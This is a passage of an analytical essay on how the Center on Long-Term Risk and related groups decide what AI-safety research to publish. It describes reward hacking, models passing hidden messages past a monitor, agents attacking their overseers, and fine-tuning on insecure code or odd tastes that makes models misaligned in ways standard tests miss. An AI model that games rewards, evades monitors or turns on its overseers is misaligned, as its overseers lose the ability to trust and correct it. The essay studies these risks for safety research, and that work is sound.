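The second route is easiest to see in a constant-sum game, where the players' scores always add up to the same total (zero, in a zero-sum game). Imagine that two players share 10 points, and one of them can choose a split of 6–4 or 4–6. A player who wants points for itself takes the 6, and so does a player who only wants its opponent to have few. Training rewards both equally, so it doesn't favor one over the other. They behave differently when the total can change. If the choice is between 5 points each and 4 for itself with none for its opponent, the self-interested player chooses the even split,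 while the spiteful one gives up a point to leave its opponent with nothing.

CLR suggested replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and choosing systems by their absolute scores rather than their rank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses a similar problem in contests between game-playing programs. CLR thought reducing spite was moderately more likely to do good than harm. The main risk it saw was that other systems would exploit a well-meaning AI they no longer feared.

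Two years before its reported experiments, CLR published a fairly full account of how an AI system might develop a preference for harming others. Anyone trying to build a spiteful system could do the opposite of what it recommends for preventing spite.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) moved from theory to experiments on real language models. It contributed to *Emergent misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and five others. The paper introduced emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. CLR hired Tan in 2025, and Warncke later led its experimental work.

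The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In each example, a user asks for help with computer code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. The user never asks for the flaw and the assistant never mentions it, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) explains. After this training, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, although nothing in the examples concerned politics or medicine.

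The headline result was that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions, which the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was only 6%, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). The lower figure is the better guide to how often such a model misbehaves in general.

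Two comparisons helped explain the effect. A model fine-tuned on similar examples with secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. The researchers also found no broad misalignment in a model fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The flawed code therefore seemed to matter less than the apparent intent to deceive the user.

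Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but saw it consistently in only two of the 12 openly available models they fine-tuned. Both had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also asked versions of one model to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed them. The version trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

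They also found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem while keeping an average of 93% of what the models had learned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four model families it covers. The two open models among them also have more than 200 billion parameters, so the two sets of results are compatible.

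### Reward hacking and inoculation prompting

CLR's next paper, whose lead author was Mia Taylor, then CLR's research director, showed that training models on a milder fault could make them misaligned. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations in which the assistant practises reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with computers. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models went on to cheat at new tasks, but only some became misaligned in other ways. Schreiber and Goldstein describe this wider misalignment as weak or absent in two smaller Qwen models.

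Another experiment trained GPT-4.1 on examples in which the assistant does nothing bad but expresses odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also made the model misaligned, while training on popular tastes did not.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) then offered a remedy, developed at CLR, in *Inoculation Prompting*. Before fine-tuning, they added an instruction to show the unwanted trait to each training example, and they removed it when testing the model. In a simple demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered later questions in English, but still often in capitals.

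They suggested that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. A model already told to speak Spanish has less reason to change its general habits to produce Spanish answers. By the same reasoning, a model that learns to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" has less reason to become malicious without that instruction.

To test this, Tan and colleagues asked each model the eight original questions 100 times and had another AI system grade the answers. The same short instruction greatly reduced misalignment from training on insecure code, reward hacking and odd tastes, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein report that misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini fell from roughly 20% to 3%.

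The remedy is incomplete. Tan and colleagues found that even the instruction "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back in a model that had learned to write insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues, including Tan, investigated this weakness and found it in other remedies too. They trained GPT-4o models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, and under 0.4% of the models' answers in standard tests were misaligned. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the rate rose to 22.3% for a model whose training examples were only 20% insecure code. The rate for GPT-4.1 reached 31.2%.

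### Whether to publish a way to make a model malicious

These papers disclose enough for anyone with access to a suitable model to repeat the experiments, including someone who wants a malicious model. Other researchers have reused the insecure-code and reward-hacking examples word for word.

The best argument for publishing is that developers were already at risk without knowing it. Companies often fine-tune models for specialised jobs, and a company that had never heard of emergent misalignment would have no reason to check whether its coding assistant had also become hostile. Someone who wants a hostile model doesn't need the finding, because they can fine-tune one on openly hostile text.

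OpenAI and Anthropic have also done follow-up research, according to CLR, and Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models. This is unusually good evidence of a benefit, because most safety papers never change how companies train their models.

Publishing the research has also let others correct it. Schreiber and Goldstein showed that many models resist the effect. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the insecure code for teaching was misaligned when a question resembled its training data. The original researchers had missed this. Private reviewers might have caught some of these problems, but few small groups would have fine-tuned a dozen more models to check a colleague's result.

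The argument against publishing these papers is that attackers could learn concealment from them. Someone who wanted to corrupt a company's model could slip bad examples into its training data, but openly hostile examples would be easy to find. Tan and colleagues showed that innocent-looking examples can do harm, and Dubiński and colleagues showed that standard tests can miss the damage. Insecure code had some effect even when it made up only 5% of the examples. But developers also benefit from knowing that standard tests can miss the damage, because otherwise they will trust those tests too much. They probably gain more than attackers do, since adding a few test questions that resemble the training data takes less work than corrupting the data.

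Tan and colleagues addressed misuse in one sentence of an appendix. They said they had run only controlled experiments, tested ways to reduce harmful behaviour rather than increase it, and released only benign data and code under a licence that prohibits misuse. A licence is unlikely to deter a saboteur. Releasing only benign data also gives limited protection, because their own experiment with odd tastes showed that harmless-looking data can make a model malicious.

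CLR's older worry about the salience of s-risks hardly arises here. CLR studies malicious personas because it thinks they are especially dangerous from an s-risk perspective, but Tan and colleagues presented inoculation as a way to control the side effects of fine-tuning and did not discuss s-risks, so a reader could learn the technique without learning about them.

### The spite experiments

In its 2025 review, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported other experiments on training conditions that may make models spiteful, and called the work "not yet published". CLR first considered how the goals a model represents early in training affect its later behaviour. It then investigated whether training a model on constant-sum games through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing well, leads to spite in other settings.

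Both questions come from the 2023 post, where CLR wrote that reducing spite might be futile if a system's early motivations had no predictable effect on its final goals, and that zero-sum games might teach a system to harm others. The idea had been public for two years, so withholding the experiments could keep only the results and the exact method private.

CLR appears not to have published a rule for deciding which of these experiments to release, and it is hard to construct one that fits what has been released. A rule of publishing remedies but withholding methods for producing misalignment would have excluded the original emergent misalignment paper, which described such a method and came out in February 2025, eight months before CLR's remedy. A rule against publishing on the wish to harm others would have excluded the 2023 post, and probably the emergent misalignment papers too.

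CLR might have treated working methods for producing spite as a special case, and it would have had a good reason. Hardly any developer wants a model that praises Nazis, but a spiteful system could be useful even to an owner who has no wish to hurt anyone, because others may give in to a system they believe will fight at any cost. A company or government in a hard negotiation could then be tempted to build one, and its rivals might follow. That would make a reliable method for producing spite more dangerous than a method for making a chatbot generally unpleasant. CLR has not given this as its reason for leaving the work unpublished.

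Less dramatic explanations fit the facts at least as well. The word "yet" suggests CLR meant to publish. Taylor left in August 2025, and the experimental team was small. The emergent misalignment paper also had outside leaders, including Betley and Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI, so CLR could not have decided alone whether to release it. But neither collaboration nor funding can be the whole explanation. CLR led the inoculation work and published it too, and the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute supported both that work and the spite research.

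Usefulness probably mattered too. Any company that fine-tunes models could try inoculation immediately by adding a sentence to its training data. A finding about constant-sum games would mainly help developers who train models to compete, and they might not change what they did until they had a tested alternative. Timing and usefulness therefore explain the difference better than a rule about hazards, although CLR could have had such a rule and kept it private.

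How CLR should handle the spite results depends partly on what they are. If constant-sum games did not make models spiteful, publishing would give an attacker almost nothing and might stop developers from abandoning a useful kind of training. If the games did make models spiteful, developers would need a warning, and CLR could tell AI companies the exact settings before anyone else. But CLR had already warned in 2023 that this was theoretically possible. A public report without the settings would add little that other researchers could check, and developers who couldn't reproduce the result might not give up a convenient way of training.

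## Open publication in cooperative AI research

The Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund CLR's unpublished experiments on spite, but it appears to have no public rule on whether grantees should publish, delay or withhold such results. It does consider risk when choosing projects, as one of the five headings in its *Assessment Criteria*. Reviewers ask whether a project could contribute to more dangerous systems and whether the applicants are managing that danger.

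This check has more force than the draft-reading EAF offered in 2019, because the Cooperative AI Foundation can refuse the money. But it happens before the research is done, so it can't catch a hazard that only appears in the results. The Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) offers to cover publication costs and explains who might read an application, but does not mention misuse or withholding findings. Neither do the Foundation's *Technical and Methodological Guidelines*. Individual grant agreements may contain further terms.

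The one detailed rule on publication requires openness. In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British government research agency, in offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of large numbers of interacting AI agents (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*). Google's charitable arm, Google.org, is also contributing. Under the Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions*, anyone who takes Google.org's money must put code under an open licence within three months of writing it. They must also make their data and other output free and easy to find with major search engines, subject to privacy law. CLR, by contrast, tends to send a Google Doc to a few known readers.

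Applicants can decline these conditions and still compete for the other funders' money, but they have to decide before they know what they will find. Suppose a team studying collusion discovers a reliable way for AI agents to hide messages from a monitor. If it has accepted Google.org's conditions, it has three months to release the code. It also has to comply with Google's AI Principles, which might give it grounds to ask for an exception, though the conditions don't mention one. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funders listed eight considerations for judging proposals. None is about misuse, although each funder may add its own requirements.

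The Cooperative AI Foundation also gave $500,000 to establish the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. It is unclear whether the lab has a disclosure policy, but Carnegie Mellon researchers Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have published both the theory of deflecting threats and detailed methods for doing it.

This openness is not due to ignorance of CLR's worries. Clifton, CLR's former executive director, is a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Conitzer is an adviser. Macroscopic Ventures, which also funds CLR, backed the Foundation with $15 million.

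### How cooperative skills can do harm

Researchers have discussed the dangers of cooperative AI since the field was new. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), an early survey, has a section on three kinds of harm. Agents that cooperate well may hurt outsiders, as when criminals use reputation systems to trade on the dark web or bidders collude in an auction. Research on cooperation may also improve skills such as deception as a by-product. Finally, some cooperation depends on coercion, since groups often keep their members honest by punishing cheats. Researchers may therefore be unable to advance cooperation without also advancing coercion.

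*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which the Foundation published, gives a fuller account. Its clearest example of a skill with two uses is commitment, which means binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty. A seller who can commit to delivering goods will find more buyers, but a hacker who can commit to unlocking a victim's files after payment is also more likely to be paid. The paper also describes the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, built to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead. The system made the threat more believable but left little chance of stopping a mistaken launch.

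Collusion has already happened with fairly simple software. After German petrol stations began using algorithms to set prices in 2017, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations. Language models can also pass each other hidden messages. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues described, GPT-4 got a secret past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5, and GPT-2 couldn't do it at all. The trend suggests that newer models are better at it.

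Hammond and colleagues included 13 case studies, one of them on AI agents that attacked their overseers without being told to. A cautious group might have left some of these out. Hammond and colleagues wrote that others had provided vignettes of possible catastrophes, while they wanted concrete examples "at a more modest scale". They presented this choice as a way of grounding their claims in evidence and didn't mention information hazards.

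### Differential progress

The Cooperative AI Foundation's main answer to these dangers is differential progress on cooperation, which means favouring research that advances cooperation more than it advances coercion. The Foundation says it wants more progress on skills that increase welfare in many settings than on skills that are also useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering others.

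Hammond and colleagues' discussion of reputation shows how the same measure could help both cooperation and extortion. If every AI agent had a unique identifier, others could look up how it had behaved before. An honest trader would build a good reputation through deals that were profitable anyway. An extortionist could build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would take a loss on each threat it carried out and then have to escape punishment. Identifiers would therefore probably help the trader more, though they would help the extortionist a little.

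Differential progress is a way of choosing what to research, while secrecy restricts who can read the results. A researcher who chooses well can publish everything and benefit from criticism and wider use. But the choice depends on a forecast. If a finding turns out to help extortionists more than traders, the principle doesn't cover what to do with it, and by then the funding conditions may require publication. Even if the forecast is correct, some harm is possible, because coercion can become easier while cooperation improves faster.

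The Cooperative AI Foundation treats the forecasting problem as unsolved. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities (High Priority)*, it invites research on how far beneficial skills can be developed separately from harmful ones. It is particularly likely to fund measures that distinguish desirable uses of a skill from undesirable ones.

The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop ways of measuring how good AI systems are at coercion. It is hard to decide whether to publish such a test, because a developer could use it to conclude that a model is too dangerous to release, but someone else could train a model to score higher on it.

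### Redirecting a threat

Baumann's work on surrogate goals, which deflect threats onto something the target doesn't value, is a good example of research meant to help targets without helping extortionists. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested surrogate goals in language-model agents in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026).

In their example, Bob has handed some business decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements, so she can threaten to burn the money instead. The payoffs below, apart from the $100, are invented.

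| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's agent gives in | +$200 | −$200 |
| It refuses and Alice runs the advertisements | −$100 | −$500 |
| It refuses and Alice burns the money | −$100 | $0 |

Suppose the agent gives in to 70% of threats. If Alice threatens to run advertisements, Bob loses an average of 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 500 = $290 per threat, and Alice gains 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 100 = $110. If she threatens to burn money instead, the agent gives in just as often and she still gains $110, but Bob loses only 0.7 × 200 = $140 because the agent's refusals no longer hurt him.

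This result doesn't depend on the 70% figure. If the agent gives in with probability *p*, the surrogate goal saves Bob 500 × (1 − *p*) dollars per threat, which is never negative, and leaves Alice's gain unchanged. Bob and Alice therefore don't need to know *p* or agree on what would be fair. This makes the surrogate goal a safe Pareto improvement. As in the 2019 agenda, Bob can also make the new threat slightly cheaper for Alice to carry out, so that she has a reason to switch.

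The scheme fails if the agent takes the new threat less seriously than the original one. An intelligent agent might notice that burnt money doesn't hurt Bob, and so give in only 20% of the time. Alice would then lose an average of $40 per threat (0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $200), so she would go back to threatening advertisements, and Bob would be no better off than before.

Oesterheld and colleagues designed one of their methods to avoid this. A language model first checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat. In a separate conversation, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, replacing a threat to burn money with a threat to run advertisements. It then answers the rewritten threat in a third conversation, which doesn't reveal that the original was harmless.

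They tested this method and three others on 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would take the threatener the same resources to carry out. With the three-step method or fine-tuning, the agent responded to the two kinds of threat much more similarly than when the model was just instructed to adopt the goal. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects, because the model handles any message without a surrogate threat in the usual way. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, so the comparison may differ with current models.

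### Why Alice or Bob might refuse

Bob could also spoil the arrangement himself. Once he loses nothing by refusing, he has a reason to tell his agent to refuse more often, and Alice may not want to take part because she expects this. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (CLR, April 2026), DiGiovanni examined two conditions that might reassure her. The first requires Bob's side to bargain as it would if Alice had declined to take part, and the second requires it to bargain as it would if it had known in advance that she would decline.

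An agent can meet the first condition and break the second. Suppose Bob's agent is dividing a sum of money with Alice and expects her to take part. It demands 60% because it thinks a failed negotiation will now do little harm, and it keeps to that demand even if she declines. Had it known she would decline, it would have demanded only 50%. DiGiovanni was unsure whether agents need to meet the second condition, and made this a question for further research.

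Oesterheld has publicly pointed out another gap in the theory: a safe Pareto improvement is better than the parties' original way of bargaining, but one of them may prefer a third option. For instance, Bob could commit his agent never to give in. If Alice believed this, she would expect to lose $100 by carrying out any threat, so she might make none, and Bob would lose nothing instead of $140. Bob might still prefer the surrogate goal if he thought Alice could commit to threatening him anyway.

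*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines when each party would choose such an improvement for itself, if agents can read each other's programs and renegotiate when their demands conflict. In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni explained that under certain assumptions every agent prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had given the others everything they demanded. One assumption is that agents commit independently, which may be unrealistic if one can announce its commitment first.

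Publication has been useful here. The theory has several weak points, and outsiders can look for answers because the researchers described them openly.

### What these papers disclose

The 2026 paper on surrogate goals explains how to build an agent that deflects threats, including the prompts, and when deflection fails. It doesn't describe what the worst threats might be. In its running example, the harm is bad publicity for a business.

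The same arithmetic applies to any harm, however. If Alice's threat would cost Bob the equivalent of $50,000 instead of $500, and his agent still refused three times in ten, the surrogate goal would save him $15,000 per threat instead of $150. Someone worried about s-risks can see why the method matters, and so can someone looking for a way to threaten people. Abstract writing removes the vivid images that Bostrom called an evocation hazard, but readers can still understand the general idea.

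The general idea is probably little help to an extortionist. Alice already knew that she could threaten Bob, and the paper offers her no way to get more from him. But Bob can't use a surrogate goal secretly. Alice has to know about it and trust that his agent really cares about it, or she will keep threatening to run advertisements. The method will therefore work better if many people and AI systems have heard of it. This is a strong reason to publish remedies that depend on the other side's understanding, but it doesn't apply to research on how to make threats more credible.

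### CLR's proposals to AI companies

The Center on Long-Term Risk worked with a smaller audience when it turned this theory into advice. In 2025 it began drafting policies that AI companies could adopt to make their systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements. It planned to develop these into concrete requests in 2026, with comments from people who work on s-risks or the safety of acausal trade, and from contacts at the companies.

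These readers were the people most likely to find mistakes, and CLR didn't give a safety reason for choosing them. It had reason to worry about mistakes because it was also studying how attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine those improvements. A company that had already adopted bad advice might be slow to drop it.

The agenda disclosed much of the thinking. DiGiovanni listed what CLR's pitch to companies would contain, including historical precedents such as single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies. He also gave an example of a rule that a company might want to change. Developers might forbid an AI system to alter its own values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone, nobody could give that approval, so the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggested an exception for surrogate goals when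 the system can't reach any humans.

DiGiovanni's examples are less abstract than the 2019 agenda. In another of them, two agents negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half the say, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could agree beforehand that if the talks fail, each will try to seize power without using such a device. DiGiovanni described the mechanism and the remedy but said little about what the device would do.

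DiGiovanni also suggested that companies could put good material about safe Pareto improvements into their models' training data. The suggestion is hard to reconcile with a general fear of giving AI systems ideas, because any explanation of how to deflect a threat must also describe the threat. CLR may have decided that the benefit outweighs that risk for this subject, or its worry about salience may never have covered bargaining theory.

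Some of the work remained private. DiGiovanni mentioned an unpublished finding that the 2024 results may not depend on agents committing independently. CLR was building a benchmark, a set of test problems that measures how well AI models do research on safe Pareto improvements. It planned to use the benchmark internally for the time being and not give it to AI companies to train on, because of "dual-use concerns about advancing general conceptual reasoning".

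CLR kept its benchmark for reasoning about bargaining to itself because it was concerned that a good test could help companies build models that reason better about everything. This is one of the clearest hazard-based reasons CLR has given for withholding a particular piece of work, and it is unrelated to suffering or extortion. Benchmarks also ordinarily need some secrecy. CLR wanted this one to test whether models could reproduce its unpublished results, and a model trained on the answers would pass too easily.

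The Center on Long-Term Risk has since released at least five more pieces on the subject, including a general model of bargaining between AI systems and its research plans for 2027. One is a guide to testing whether current models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later. Its author invited possible collaborators to get in touch and offered them access to a private code repository.

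CLR appears not to have published a finished version of its requests to companies. It would probably lose little by doing so, because the agenda already describes their main contents. CLR also intends the requests for technical staff who may know nothing about the theory, so they are unlikely to stay within a small group. A public version would let people outside CLR's network check whether a proposed change, such as the exception to the rule on altering values, would create a loophole for a misaligned system.

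## Public outreach about suffering risks

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is writing its requests for AI companies, but its predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), wrote for anyone interested. In a short history of itself, CLR says that up to 2016 FRI also worked to create "basic awareness" of s-risks among effective altruists. The main texts included Tomasik's 2011 essay and *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering: A Neglected Priority* by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor (2016).

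In 2017 Max Daniel, then at FRI and later on CLR's board, gave a talk called *S-risks: Why they are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them* at an effective altruism conference in Boston. The same year, Gloor and Kaj Sotala published a journal article on how superintelligence might cause or prevent astronomical suffering, and Tobias Baumann wrote an online introduction to s-risks. CLR kept the early essays online after it took over from FRI. The EA Forum's reference page *S-risk* recommends CLR's copies of the essays by Tomasik and by Althaus and Gloor.

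EAF then moved away from publicly advocating the moral view that reducing suffering deserves priority. It later explained that until 2018 there had been little collaboration between people worried about s-risks and people worried about extinction, and that its work had therefore received less attention than it could have. Feedback it sought from other effective altruists had led it to do less advocacy, and it encouraged others who cared about s-risks to do the same. Some of the people it asked presumably disagreed with its ethics and would have preferred less advocacy for that reason.

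EAF still sought some publicity. It planned to present its research agenda on podcasts and at a large conference in 2020, and it wanted s-risks to become a well-established priority among longtermists, a group small enough for a few staff to reach largely in person.

### Calls, seminars and retreats

In 2019 EAF advised 13 people on research or careers and sent its newsletter to about 70 researchers. The following year, CLR's staff spoke at seven organisations, including four academic centres in Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020). After that, CLR relied mostly on individual calls, an introductory course and a summer fellowship for new researchers.

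| Year | Individual calls and meetings | Introductory course | Summer fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Over 70 | Two seminars, about 15 people each | 14 |
| 2022 | Over 150 | Two fellowships, seven people each | 9 |
| 2023 | Number not given | None reported | 10 |
| 2025 | Number not given | First Foundations Course | 4 |

CLR also held a retreat on s-risks for 33 people in October 2022. Participants estimated it was about eight times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, though they were not a neutral sample, since they had chosen to spend several days there.

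The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) described the growth of its community as "modest" in both 2021 and 2022. In its 2022 review, CLR mentioned that it lacked staff for events and resources and that its caution limited outreach. The effects of these two constraints are hard to separate. But CLR more than doubled its calls in 2022 and still judged its progress very similar to the year before, which suggests that more calls alone would not have helped much.

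CLR hoped that its 2022 contacts would yield five to ten really valuable members. If it found that many every year, reaching 100 would take 10 to 20 years, which helps explain why CLR expected stagnation without mass outreach.

Small programmes can still matter a lot to a small group. Mia Taylor and Daniel Tan, who led CLR's papers on reward hacking and inoculation prompting, both joined after summer fellowships. Personal contact also helps with EAF's old worry about violence, because someone on a call can correct a misunderstanding or notice that the other person has alarming ideas, while an essay's writer usually doesn't learn who read it.

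### A beginner's guide and a course

At the end of 2022, CLR planned to investigate which kind of mass outreach within effective altruism would be most helpful, such as online content, talks or podcasts. It also wanted to produce reading lists, a career guide and introductory material if it could hire more people. Tristan Cook planned to model how information hazards spread, which might have helped CLR decide how much outreach to do.

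Clifton did not mention Cook's model or a study of mass outreach when reviewing 2023. CLR lost its community-building staff that year and could not replace them immediately because its funding was uncertain. By December, it had hired a new community manager.

On 17 October 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) posted a link on the Effective Altruism Forum to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, a free introduction. A year earlier, CLR had said that making s-risks more salient could be harmful, and an introduction for beginners can hardly avoid doing that. CLR doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it shared the guide. It may have changed its mind, or it may have worried mainly about details that the guide leaves out.

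In the guide, DiGiovanni gave only brief advice on what to do next, suggesting that readers donate, learn about the relevant research fields, and contact CLR or the Center for Reducing Suffering for career advice. Readers who wanted to know more had to get in touch. One reader asked for reading lists, possible research topics and concrete opportunities. CLR had wanted to provide some of these a year earlier, so their absence is more likely due to a shortage of staff than to secrecy.

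The courses became more public too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2024 S-risk Intro Fellowship* was a six-week programme for effective altruists, with three to five hours of work a week. It covered malevolent people and conflict between AI systems, which CLR considered the most important sources of s-risk. CLR split the programme in two, as Faville (2024) reported in *Announcing the CLR Foundations Course and CLR S-Risk Seminars*.

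The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) recommended the Foundations Course to people who had talked with its staff about s-risks for less than ten hours. Its *CLR S-Risk Seminars* were open only to people who had taken that course or already knew as much. CLR said this was because the seminars would be more technical and some might require specialised knowledge. That is an ordinary teaching reason, though the restriction looks like selective disclosure.

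After more staff left in 2024 and 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gave community building a lower priority. It still received a record number of applications for its 2025 summer fellowship, but took only four people to keep its standards high and give each fellow enough attention. By then, CLR's caution about publicity can't have been the main limit on the programme. More publicity would have attracted more applicants, perhaps including better ones, but CLR would also have had to reject more people.

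The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now calls its course the Fundamentals Program and scheduled two rounds for 2026. It advertised the first, which began in January, on the Effective Altruism Forum. The second runs from 20 November to 21 December and takes about five hours a week, according to *CLR Fundamentals Program*. Anyone can apply, but CLR designed the course for people who are seriously considering a career in its priority areas or already work in a related field such as AI governance. CLR also offers a course on safe Pareto improvements.

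CLR's recruiting plans were similarly selective. It wanted to hire a community coordinator in 2026 to work with people who had connections at AI companies, coordinate researchers on acausal safety and find promising candidates for its programmes. CLR's work has become much easier to discover, but it is still trying to reach potential colleagues rather than a large public audience.

### The Center for Reducing Suffering

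Soon after the Center for Reducing Suffering started, Baumann said in a public question-and-answer session that his group hoped to get a research project on reducing suffering going, partly "by convincing others to share our concerns". Asked what great success would look like after ten years, he said that many more thoughtful people would care about s-risks and that research would have spread into universities or other social movements. He also said the group could fail if its ideas never gained much traction.

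Baumann also said that people wrongly believed suffering-focused views had dangerous implications, such as a duty to destroy the world. EAF had worried about the same misunderstanding and concluded that authors should promote pessimism less. Baumann instead proposed explaining the views better, including the many that are much less extreme than negative utilitarianism. An explanation can correct readers who already have the wrong idea, but it can also introduce the idea to people who had never thought of it. Neither Baumann nor EAF has measured which happens more often.

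In October 2022, Baumann published *Avoiding the Worst*, a book of about 100 pages. Baumann (2022) explained in *New book on s-risks* that no comprehensive introduction to the subject existed and that he hoped the book would strengthen interest in it. He was on CLR's board at the time, and the board's duties included discussing strategy with CLR's staff, who were worried about salience.

Baumann's book did not necessarily conflict with CLR's approach. Baumann wrote mainly for longtermist effective altruists, whom CLR also hoped to reach, and concentrated on s-risks that were realistic and avoidable. Five of the book's 11 chapters are about reducing s-risks, including one on better politics. Board members can also disagree with staff. But CLR evidently did not expect everyone who helped run it to avoid publicity.

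The discussion under Baumann's announcement soon became more lurid. One commenter described a novel in which a society torments uploaded minds in digital hells. Woods, who would later criticise secrecy about s-risks, linked to a horrifying one-minute comic. When the two discussed why a machine might behave like the one in the comic, Woods suggested that someone might accidentally reverse its goal, or that a dictator might use it to punish an ethnic group. Even sober writing can prompt the kind of conversation that Bostrom's evocation hazard describes.

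Baumann also had little control over the book's format once it was out. Within about ten days, a reader had turned it into a computer-read podcast. This was hardly a problem for Baumann, whose group later produced its own audiobook. On its *Download* page, the Center for Reducing Suffering offers free electronic and audio copies and a limited number of printed ones, and asks readers to pass the book on.

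The Center for Reducing Suffering has since widened its outreach. In 2023 it launched a newsletter and a page for newcomers, and Baumann appeared on several podcasts, including that of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The center started an s-risk fellowship in 2024. In 2026 it offered a six-week course on suffering-focused ethics that covers the strongest objections to such views, which is broadly in line with EAF's 2019 guidelines.

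This work costs fairly little. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) had usually spent about $125,000 a year, but expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026 after growing to seven people, many of them part-time.

The Center for Reducing Suffering wrote in its *Strategic Plan* that it needed to "connect with a broader set of people" because too few cared about all sentient beings. It also called thinking only about numbers misguided, and wanted a stable movement with healthy norms. It offers journalists only the interviews it considers appropriate and useful to its aims.

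It appears to have published no comparable view on information hazards. The strategic plan doesn't mention them. The plan does mention the danger of doing harm by accident, but recommends careful thought and evidence rather than secrecy.

Funding may explain part of the difference from CLR. According to *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), individual donors provide all of the Center for Reducing Suffering's funding. It therefore has no institutional funder like Open Philanthropy, which told EAF in 2019 that work on s-risks needed careful communication. The subject matter also differs. Writing about ethics and politics involves fewer technical details to worry about than studying how AI systems might threaten each other.

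### Restraint when others publish

Larger outlets have also covered s-risks. The careers charity 80,000 Hours rated them a "potential highest priority area" in 2022 and now lists them among its "Emerging priorities", along with space governance and the moral status of digital minds. In 2024 Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that explains ideas through cartoons, made a video about s-risks. The video opens with the question of whether anything could be worse than human extinction.

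An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering describes the video's comparison of the future to a lottery, in which preventing extinction is like buying more tickets, some of which are s-risks. As an invented example, suppose humanity has a 20% chance of extinction, and 1% of the futures in which it survives contain an s-risk. The overall chance of an s-risk is then 0.8 × 1%, or 0.8%. Cutting the chance of extinction to 10% raises the chance of an s-risk to 0.9%. If people also halve the share of surviving futures that contain an s-risk, the chance falls to 0.45%.

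The essay concludes that reducing s-risks makes the average ticket better, whether or not anyone wants more tickets. A reader could draw a much worse conclusion from the first half of the calculation, which is what EAF feared. The comparison goes back to Althaus and Gloor's 2016 essay. FRI had already published the argument by the time EAF wrote its guidelines, so anyone could turn it into a cartoon.

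One group's restraint can still help after an idea becomes public, because renewed discussion can create what Bostrom called an attention hazard. But the effect may be small. Suppose 50,000 people learn about s-risks from other sources, and a campaign by CLR would reach 10,000 people, including 8,000 of the same people. By staying quiet, CLR would reduce the total audience from 52,000 to 50,000, or about 4%. It would also leave those 8,000 people without its own, probably more careful, account.

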